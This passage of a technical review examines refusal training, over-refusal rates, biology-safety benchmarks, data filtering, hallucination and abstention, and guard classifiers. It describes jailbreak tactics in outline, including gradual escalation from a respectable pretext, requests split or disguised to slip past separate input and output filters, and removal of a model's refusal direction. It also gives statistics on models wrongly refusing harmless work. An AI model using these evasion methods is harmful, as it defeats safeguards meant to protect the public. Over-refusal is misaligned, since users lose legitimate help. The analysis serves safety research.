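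| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

A few well-chosen examples helped far more than a large general set, but the model still refused most of the difficult harmless prompts and answered more of the harmful ones. When the trigger examples were less similar to the original requests, the model answered fewer harmful prompts (3.5% to 4.2% of SorryBench) but refused more than half of the ordinary chat requests. All these figures come from searches for stock refusal phrases, which miss refusals worded in unusual ways.

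The Alpaca column is also an extreme case. Kim and Kim also mixed Alpaca examples with refusals, and their Llama model still solved 57% of the problems in the same mathematics test. When Xue and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning using a rule-based reward, the model refused none of the mathematics problems with either set of helpful examples. It still refused 98% of the difficult harmless prompts with Alpaca and 57% with the trigger examples. False refusals of clearly unrelated work therefore seem avoidable with ordinary care, but false refusals of harmless questions that resemble the harmful examples remain hard to prevent.

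### Training on the reasons alone

Kim and Kim examined the replies in the training data instead of the requests. They split each reply into a stock refusal and the reasons that follow it. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) on different versions of the same 256 safety examples, mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones. XSTest and OKTest measured how many harmless questions that sound alarming each model answered, and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct measured how often it complied with harmful ones. These are the results for Llama.

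| Replies in the training data | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench complied | MaliciousInstruct complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, citing possible harm, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the second model replied that this was highly illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for any problem with the house. The refusal was clear, although the model never stated it.

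Two further experiments suggest that repeating the same opening, as well as the words "I can't help", made the models more cautious. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every list of reasons, the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 71% to 44%, even though this opening contains no refusal. When they used 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of one, the share was 55%, higher than with a single statement but lower than with none. A fixed opening seems to let the model settle its reply early, based on any alarming word in the question.

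In another experiment, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training items that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. Answer rates for questions with the other words mostly changed little. But the share of "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 42% or less whichever word they chose, so the effect is less specific than the other results suggest.

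The improvement comes with a small loss of safety. For Mistral, training on reasons that name the requested act raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 49% to 83%, but compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 8%. With reasons reworded to avoid naming the act, the figures were 69% and 3%. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on both parts. Llama complied with an average of 20% of the prompts when trained on reasons alone and 21% when trained on both, and Mistral with 15% and 16%. These are small models trained on a few hundred safety examples, and a large commercial model may respond differently. Still, a developer can easily try the change, since it only requires editing the replies.

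The results also fit with deliberative alignment, which likewise trains the model on reasons. A reason that mentions counterfeiting connects the refusal to counterfeiting, whereas "I can't help with that" could apply to any part of the request.

### Where commercial models draw the line in biology

Commercial models have had much more safety training than these experimental ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on biology, where much dangerous knowledge is also useful for medicine. The test comes from SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological threats, and fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. In 249 prompts, the user asks for information that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as ways to obtain dangerous pathogens, and models should refuse ordinary users. Another 149 concern research that models should discuss with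 verified scientists but not with the public. The remaining 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them.

Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times. The share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the Claude models that refused dangerous prompts most reliably. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the harmless prompts, wrongly refusing about 34 of the 144, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

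These false refusals clustered in harmless questions about subjects such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons, which Marshall and colleagues call "close-to-boundary" themes. The dataset deliberately includes many such questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the false refusals to errors of judgment at the edge of risk rather than blanket refusals of biology. That seems right, but it's little help to a virologist, most of whose questions are near that edge. Anthropic's models also refused conceptual questions, not only practical ones, more often than other developers' models did.

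Even the strictest models had a gap in one theme, which SecureBio does not identify for safety reasons. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most reliable Claude models failed to refuse, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. So a model can be too strict about one part of a subject and too lenient about another.

BioTIER doesn't isolate the effect of training, because it also counts refusals by the provider's filter. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones barely changed. The share of its refusals that came from outside the model went from none to nearly all, so Google probably changed the system around the model more than the model itself. Over the same period, the refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0%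 for Grok 4.20.

The best result for a model with downloadable weights was 47.1%, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and an attacker could use it when other models refuse. Strict refusals in those models therefore give only partial protection. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers may be less accurate or less useful than a stronger model's, but BioTIER measures only whether the requested information is present.

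### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals, for example by deleting the refusal direction. A developer who plans to publish the weights may therefore prefer to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this ability to security material in the general data used for mid-training (the stage between pre-training and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

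Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

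The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, since someone who understands a program thoroughly can often see how to break it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a later test in which the released model matched one of Anthropic's strongest models of June 2026 on three simulated networks.

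Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what the world's most capable models could already do. It also argues that open models help defenders, for instance when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Trained refusals would not have been a strong alternative. In government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

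Leaving material out of the training data may work better where the dangerous knowledge consists of particular facts that a model can't work out from general principles, perhaps a laboratory procedure that depends on years of trial and error. Even then, filtering may not keep the knowledge out. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers had left out dangerous pathogens, but researchers found that harmful knowledge could persist in the models and that common techniques, including further training, could recover it.

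Omitting information from the training data also affects all users equally. A model trained without information about a toxin can't provide it to a poisoner or a doctor, and it may generate a guess instead of a statement that it lacks the information. Training the model to refuse at least keeps the information available for users the developer decides to trust.

### How far a model can learn when to refuse

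General models can learn a lot about when to refuse. Given the encoded request, o1 applied its policy to a form of words that probably wasn't in its safety examples. Training on reasons helped small models with new questions, and most of the models in BioTIER answered almost every harmless biology question. Teaching the policy and judging the content of the answer both seem to generalise better than collecting more examples of refusals.

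Models do worse when the danger is in something other than the wording of a request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. LatchBio, the company behind the test, concludes in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that refusals follow the surface language of a request. An agent may refuse a routine task because of a flagged word and miss a hazard concealed in a protein structure file. Better training could reduce this failure, since the file contains evidence of the hazard.

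No amount of training on text can separate two people who send the same words for different purposes. Let q be the share of people sending a particular request who intend harm, D the extra harm from answering one of them, and F the harm from refusing one of the others. Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone when

qD > (1 − q)F.

Training can improve a model's estimates of these quantities, but the model still has to treat identical requests alike. If a user asks how to make a pandemic virus, D is so large that the model should refuse even if q is tiny. For the death cap question from the cooking app, D is small and F could be somebody's life, so the model should answer.

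Most difficult requests fall between these cases. Safe completion makes them easier to handle, because a general answer can have a much smaller D than a full one and still be of some use to an honest person. Attackers adapt to this too. Yuan and colleagues describe jailbreaks that start with a respectable pretext, such as coursework or security research, and move gradually from general discussion to quantities and working code. A model that judges each answer by its content can refuse the final step, but it will also refuse a student who really needs that answer.

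BioTIER contains 149 questions for which the right response depends on who is asking. A verified virologist should get an answer and an anonymous user should not, even if both type the same sentence. The model can learn that rule, but it can apply it only with reliable information about the user from outside the request, such as a verified account.

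## Whether refusal training makes a model less accurate

Safety tuning changes weights that a model uses for every answer, so it might make the model state more falsehoods, leave more questions unanswered or reason worse. Many tests report only the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and that share falls in all three cases.

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. After safety tuning, it declines 20 of them, including 14 that it would have answered correctly. Its score falls from 70 to 56, but its wrong answers also fall from 30 to 24. The model has become less useful but, if anything, less misleading. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the small model refused 96% of school mathematics problems. It would score at most 4% on them even if every answer it gave was correct.

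It is harder to tell whether refusal training makes a model say more false things, and most of the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from research into how a model comes to say "I don't know".

### How a model comes to say that it can't answer

If a text asks for the birthday of someone a base model knows nothing about, the model gives a date because a date is a likely continuation. Post-training teaches it to abstain instead, which requires some internal signal that it lacks the answer.

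Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for that sign in two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Yellow Submarine" activated the first and "Turquoise Submarine" the second. The feature for unknown names was also active more often for songs released after the models' training data ended.

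To test whether these features affect the answer, they steered the chat version of the smaller model. Steering adds a multiple α of a feature's direction d to the activations x:

x′ = x + αd.

Adding the direction for unknown names made the model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also decline a question about a famous basketball player. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the direction for known names was added. Overall, adding that direction reduced abstentions only slightly, while removing the direction for unknown names from the weights reduced them a lot. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

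Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to a new response.

Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to contain a similar mechanism, in which "can't answer" is the default. Features that promote this response are active for any user question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name suppresses the default and the model answers "basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default stays active and the model apologises and replies that it has no record of him.

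The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the answer. A user asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name activated the features for familiar names, which suppressed "can't answer". The model then gave a plausible title for a researcher in his field, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. Artificially weakening the familiar-name features made it decline in Karpathy's case too.

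If this account is right, refusal training that strengthens "can't answer" in general should make a model say less and invent less. To produce new falsehoods, the training would have to make the model treat unfamiliar things as familiar or damage the facts it has stored, and it isn't obvious why training a plain refusal would do either. One possible reason is that refusals of dangerous requests and factual errors depend on the same parts of the network.

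### More truthful, less likely to refuse

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of such shared parts. The researchers first tested two existing methods for making a model more truthful while it runs. One, called ITI, adjusts selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The other, TruthX, learns a "truthful" direction in the activations. Both raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as how long people must wait before reporting a missing person. Both also made the model answer harmful requests more often.

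Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a single direction that controls truthfulness. They trained an addition to the network, small enough to amount to one direction, on TruthfulQA questions with wrong answers. Steering along this direction makes the model less truthful, and steering against it (a negative α) makes it more truthful. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 judged which answers were unsafe.

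| α | TruthfulQA score | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering (α = −2) reduced safety slightly but raised truthfulness by only 1.2 points, compared with 11.7 for the strongest steering. The next step up in strength added 4.6 points and raised attack success on AdvBench from 2.2% to 27.9%. No setting raised truthfulness much without weakening refusals.

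To explain the link, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time. For each question they had a right and a wrong answer, and they measured how far the log-probability of each fell without the head. A head's influence is

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer),

so a positive C means that the head supports the wrong answer. They repeated this with harmful requests, comparing a refusal with a harmful answer. Some of the heads that supported wrong answers also supported refusals. Steering towards truthfulness weakened these heads and so weakened refusal. When the team interfered with the 20 heads that overlapped most, without any steering, the model also answered many more harmful requests.

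There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. To find the refusal heads, the team used 157 prompts on which the truthfulness steering had already broken the model's refusals, which favours heads that the steering affects. Strong steering may also have damaged the model more generally. Two of the published sample answers begin "I'm't excited to talk about a virus" and "I'm'd be happy to help you", errors that an undamaged model would be unlikely to make.

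In another sample, meant to show the benefit of a more truthful model, the model cites FBI statistics to answer a question about crime and ethnicity that the ordinary model refuses. However, the rates it lists include 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9 per 100,000 people. The repeated digits suggest that the model invented them, in which case the ordinary model's refusal prevented a hallucination.

The loss of safety does not seem limited to one model. With ITI, Llama 2 chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters answered 26%, 9% and 21% of the AdvBench requests, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues give no rates for these models without ITI, but *ARREST* (Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.2% for the unaltered 7-billion-parameter model, though it counts refusals differently.

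### Protecting refusals while the model learns something else

The proposed remedy deals with ordinary fine-tuning, which can also weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. Mahmoud and colleagues blame the same shared heads. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the features in those heads that are active for refusals from the features that go with wrong answers. The refusal features span a subspace S. Before each training step, the method removes from the proposed update g the part that lies in S:

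g′ = g − Π(g), where Π(g) is the projection of g onto S.

The model can then learn its new task without changing the refusal features. This operation protects refusals here, but an attacker can also use it to delete the refusal direction.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions, mixed with harmful instructions and harmful replies equal to a tenth of the original data. SafeLoRA, SaLoRA and SAP are earlier methods with the same purpose. They used a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, on which the original model scores 34.8% instead of 14.4%.

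| Fine-tuning method | Attack success, AdvBench | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Commonsense tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.8% | 34.8% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary (LoRA) | 55.2% | 34.0% | 75.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 41.0% | 34.5% | 75.4% |
| SaLoRA | 12.1% | 27.5% | 45.9% |
| SAP | 2.9% | 26.6% | 64.3% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 4.0% | 37.8% | 73.6% |

These results are better evidence of how refusal affects accuracy than the steering results are. SAP preserved most refusals but lost eight points of truthfulness, which is consistent with a trade-off, while the new method preserved nearly as many and gained three points. With Qwen2.5-7B, the new method kept attack success on AdvBench at zero while the TruthfulQA score rose from 47.3% to 50.2%. A model can therefore keep its refusals without becoming less truthful, and the losses under SAP and SaLoRA probably come from the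 way those methods restrict learning. SaLoRA's low commonsense score also suggests general damage to the model.

Neither experiment settles whether refusal training causes hallucination. In the steering experiment, refusals fell when the model was made more truthful, and the fine-tuning experiment preserved refusals that the model already had. Shared heads don't guarantee that the effect also runs the other way. Testing that would require adding refusal training and counting the false statements.

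The steering table has one row in the reverse direction, α = 1, where the model became less truthful and slightly safer. But AdvBench has about 500 prompts, so the change from 0.8% to 0.2% amounts to three answers. The model also had little room to improve, since it already refused more than 99% of harmful requests. All of the detailed results come from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

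Dasgupta and colleagues start from a more optimistic hypothesis, that falsehoods and unsafe answers both come from the same kind of distortion in a model's activations. They trained small external networks to correct the activations without changing the model's weights. One version raised Vicuna 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 15% to 36%. Another reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench for the base Llama 2 7B model from 84% to 46%. But they trained the two versions separately and didn't report whether the safety version changed factual accuracy or the factual version changed safety, so their results aren't evidence for or against the trade-off.

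### What fine-tuning does to facts

To test directly whether refusal training makes a model less accurate, a developer would tune one copy of a model for safety and a second copy on the same data without the safety examples, then ask both the same ordinary factual questions. Evaluators would count correct answers, false statements, abstentions and refusals separately. None of these studies does this, although research on other kinds of fine-tuning comes fairly close.

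*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a controlled test in which researchers fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, some of which it already knew and some of which were new to it. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format of the task and reached 93% accuracy on questions held back for testing. As it began to learn the new facts, its accuracy on the held-back questions fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers repeated the training without the new facts, which shows that those facts caused the errors, rather than fine-tuning itself. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the harm from unfamiliar facts with general instruction data, which is closer to what developers use.

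This is reassuring about the simplest kind of refusal training, since "Sorry, but I can't help with that" contains no facts to learn, but a little less reassuring about the newer methods. A refusal that gives reasons may mention the maximum sentence for counterfeiting, and a safe completion may contain a good deal of chemistry or medicine. If those facts are new to the model, learning them might interfere with what it already knows. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a developer could reduce the risk by having the model write its own training replies and then checking them.

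Preference training poses a separate risk to accuracy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary direct preference optimization often made models hallucinate more. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the hallucination rate rose from 11% to 15% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 2.0% to 2.4% for Qwen2-7B. This is probably because preference labels can reward fluent, specific answers even when they are false. A version of the training that also accounts for factual accuracy lowered the rates, but it made one of the seven models, Qwen3-8B, slightly less helpful.

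Developers often use preference training to teach refusals and helpfulness together. If the resulting model states more falsehoods, the helpfulness examples may be the cause, but a developer who compared the model only before and after training would blame the refusals. The second copy in the experiment described above is meant to prevent that mistake.

### Training that removes "I don't know", and training that restores it

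Reinforcement learning for mathematics provides clearer evidence about abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. That reply earned the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing instead could raise the reward but never lower it.

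The models largely stopped abstaining after the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this the hallucination tax.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows the kind of error that results. In the original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Shi and colleagues deleted the condition that the numbers start at 1. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits the numbers from 27 to 44, but 7 still fits the numbers from 1 to 69, so the correct response is that the erased number can't be determined.

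To repair the damage, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems from the training set unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these, and rewarded only the response "I don't know" on those problems. The table compares models trained with and without the unanswerable problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
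|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Correct on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Correct on competition problems (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

The models were trained only on mathematics, but they also learned to abstain on factual questions such as where all aliens are located. This is an encouraging sign that a general model can learn the limits of its own knowledge.

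Training on too many unanswerable problems can make a model less accurate on solvable ones. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The right proportion varies between models. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model still abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable word problems when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and it needed about 30%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty examples. In a manual check, only 87% of o3-mini's alterations were sound, so the training probably rewarded "I don't know" for some problems that had an answer.

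The 99% result on factual questions also calls for some caution, because that test contained only unanswerable questions. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100%. All the tests with answerable questions were about mathematics, or mathematics and physics, so we can't tell from these results how many ordinary factual questions the retrained models would have wrongly declined.

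Still, this evidence runs against the worry that refusal training makes a model less accurate. Removing abstention increased false answers, and restoring it reduced them but also removed some correct ones. Similarly, according to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, as quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, including training data that encourages refusals to minimise hallucinations improved the model's factuality. These results all concern abstention. It is an open question whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests has any of the same benefit.

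### The safety tax on reasoning

The best evidence that safety tuning itself damages answers concerns reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) follows a model through two stages of training. Reasoning training made it better at reasoning and less safe, and safety training afterwards restored the safety but made it worse at reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) turns this into a definition. Let J(θ₀) be the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards. The change is

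Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and if Δ is negative, the safety tax is the size of the drop. If performance stays the same or improves, there is no tax.

Models seem to lose more general ability as training makes them safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. The survey also covers an earlier study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. This last finding comes closest to showing a loss of factual accuracy, though that kind of training aims at helpfulness as well as safety.

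Researchers have tried many remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and using safety examples with shorter chains of thought. Merging models worked best in the earlier study. *SAVeR$^2$* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning on examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check. The survey concludes that the remedies it covers reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. It defines the tax as something safety tuning "will inevitably" cause, which seems too strong. When Xue and colleagues' models learned refusals through reinforcement learning, they refused no school mathematics problems, so at least one cause of lower scores is avoidable.

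The definition also leaves out something that matters to the user. A model's score on a reasoning test can be written as

J = (1 − r)a,

where r is the share of problems it refuses and a is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model refuses nothing and solves 80% of the problems. If it later refuses 10% and still solves 80% of the others, its score is 72%. The tax is 8 points, although the model reasons as well as before. If it refuses nothing and solves 72%, the tax is the same, but 8 more answers in every 100 are now wrong. A measurement of the tax should therefore report r and a separately.

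### After unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The model still has to reply when a user asks about the removed knowledge, and training that only makes the right answer less likely doesn't determine what the model will say instead.

Removing a fact from a model could lead it to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Suppose a developer removes the time that death cap poisoning takes to show symptoms. The model has read a great deal about mushrooms, so the name "death cap" is still familiar to it. If that familiarity suppresses the "can't answer" response, as it did with Karpathy's name, the model may give a plausible but wrong time, such as thirty minutes.

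This is only a prediction from the mechanism, and some models may abstain or produce nonsense. A developer can test this by asking the model about the removed facts and closely related ones, and counting false answers separately from abstentions. Training the model to say "I don't know" about the removed subject should help, though that reply is an evasion if the knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

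### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many false statements to causes unrelated to refusals. Some of these errors arise in pre-training. For example, a birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors.

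Post-training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

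Their alternative is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The evaluator chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

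p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0,

and the left side simplifies to p − t. So answering pays only when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 90%, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, where wrong answers lose no points, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making.

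Under this rule, whether safety tuning improved the imaginary model at the start of this discussion also depends on the penalty for errors. The model gave 70 correct and 30 wrong answers before tuning, and 56 correct and 24 wrong afterwards. With a penalty of 1 point per error, tuning lowers its score from 40 to 32, but with a penalty of 3 points, tuning raises it from −20 to −16. The two versions tie at t = 0.7, because the model would have been right on 70% of the questions it declined. A model that declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong would start to outscore its untuned version at a much lower threshold.

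Real models show the same reversal. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two once the questions stated how errors would be scored. This let it guess when the scoring favored guessing.

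They also tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations in four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every error penalty they tried. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

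Without the method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, even though their instructions included the penalty. They would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A medical service might set t at 0.99 because an invented dose could kill someone, while a quiz app, where a mistake does little harm, might set it at 0.5. The rule also treats an answer as right, wrong or missing, which doesn't fit a long reply with one error. Policy refusals need to be counted separately because they aren't a sign of uncertainty.

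The table brings the different kinds of training together. "Omissions" includes both abstentions and refusals.

| Training or intervention | False statements | Omissions | Reasoning | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning | No direct count before and after; no clear reason for plain refusals to add any | More false refusals, depending on the examples | Often lower scores, which may include refusals | Good for omissions, fair for reasoning, weak for false statements |
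| Steering towards truthfulness | Fewer on TruthfulQA | Far fewer refusals of harmful requests when steering is strong | Not measured | Fair: several methods, one team, mostly small models |
| Fine-tuning on facts new to the model | More: accuracy on other facts fell by about 15 points | Not measured | Not measured | Good: controlled and reproduced |
| Ordinary preference training | Often more | Not measured | Not measured | Fair: several small models |
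| Reinforcement learning for mathematics | More, on unanswerable questions | Far fewer abstentions | Better | Good: four small models, three tests |
| The same with unanswerable problems added | Fewer, on unanswerable questions | More abstentions, some of them mistaken | Slightly lower at 10%, often clearly lower at 50% | Good for mathematics, weaker for ordinary facts |
| Unlearning | Possibly more, where the subject remains familiar | Depends on what replaces the lost answer | Unknown | Weak: a prediction from the mechanism |

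## Building a separate filter around the model

A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't make the model itself less accurate, but it can still block harmless requests and miss attacks. The developer must choose what the filter inspects, what kind of program it uses to classify what it inspects, where to set the threshold and what happens to a flagged request.

### What the filter inspects

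An input filter can stop a request before the main model runs, but it has to predict how the model would reply. An output filter checks the reply itself, so it can allow a harmless answer to an alarming question. However, the model has to generate the answer first, and the user must either wait for the check or start reading text that the filter may cut off.

When the prompt and answer are checked separately, an attacker can scatter a request or have the model disguise its answer so that neither side looks harmful alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an exchange classifier, a guard model that reads the prompt and then rechecks it together with the growing answer every few tokens. They compared it with Anthropic's previous system, which used separate input and output classifiers. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses,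 looked for a single method that would extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the previous system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but with so few vulnerabilities found, this could be luck. At the old rate, 226,000 independent attempts would reveal about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model now read the answers.

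A filter that forces attackers to disguise their requests also makes the answers they get less reliable, even if no one has built in false answers. Under two attacks that disguise requests, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

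A filter can also inspect the model's activations. Only someone who runs the model can do this, which excludes a company that uses another company's model over the internet.

### What does the judging

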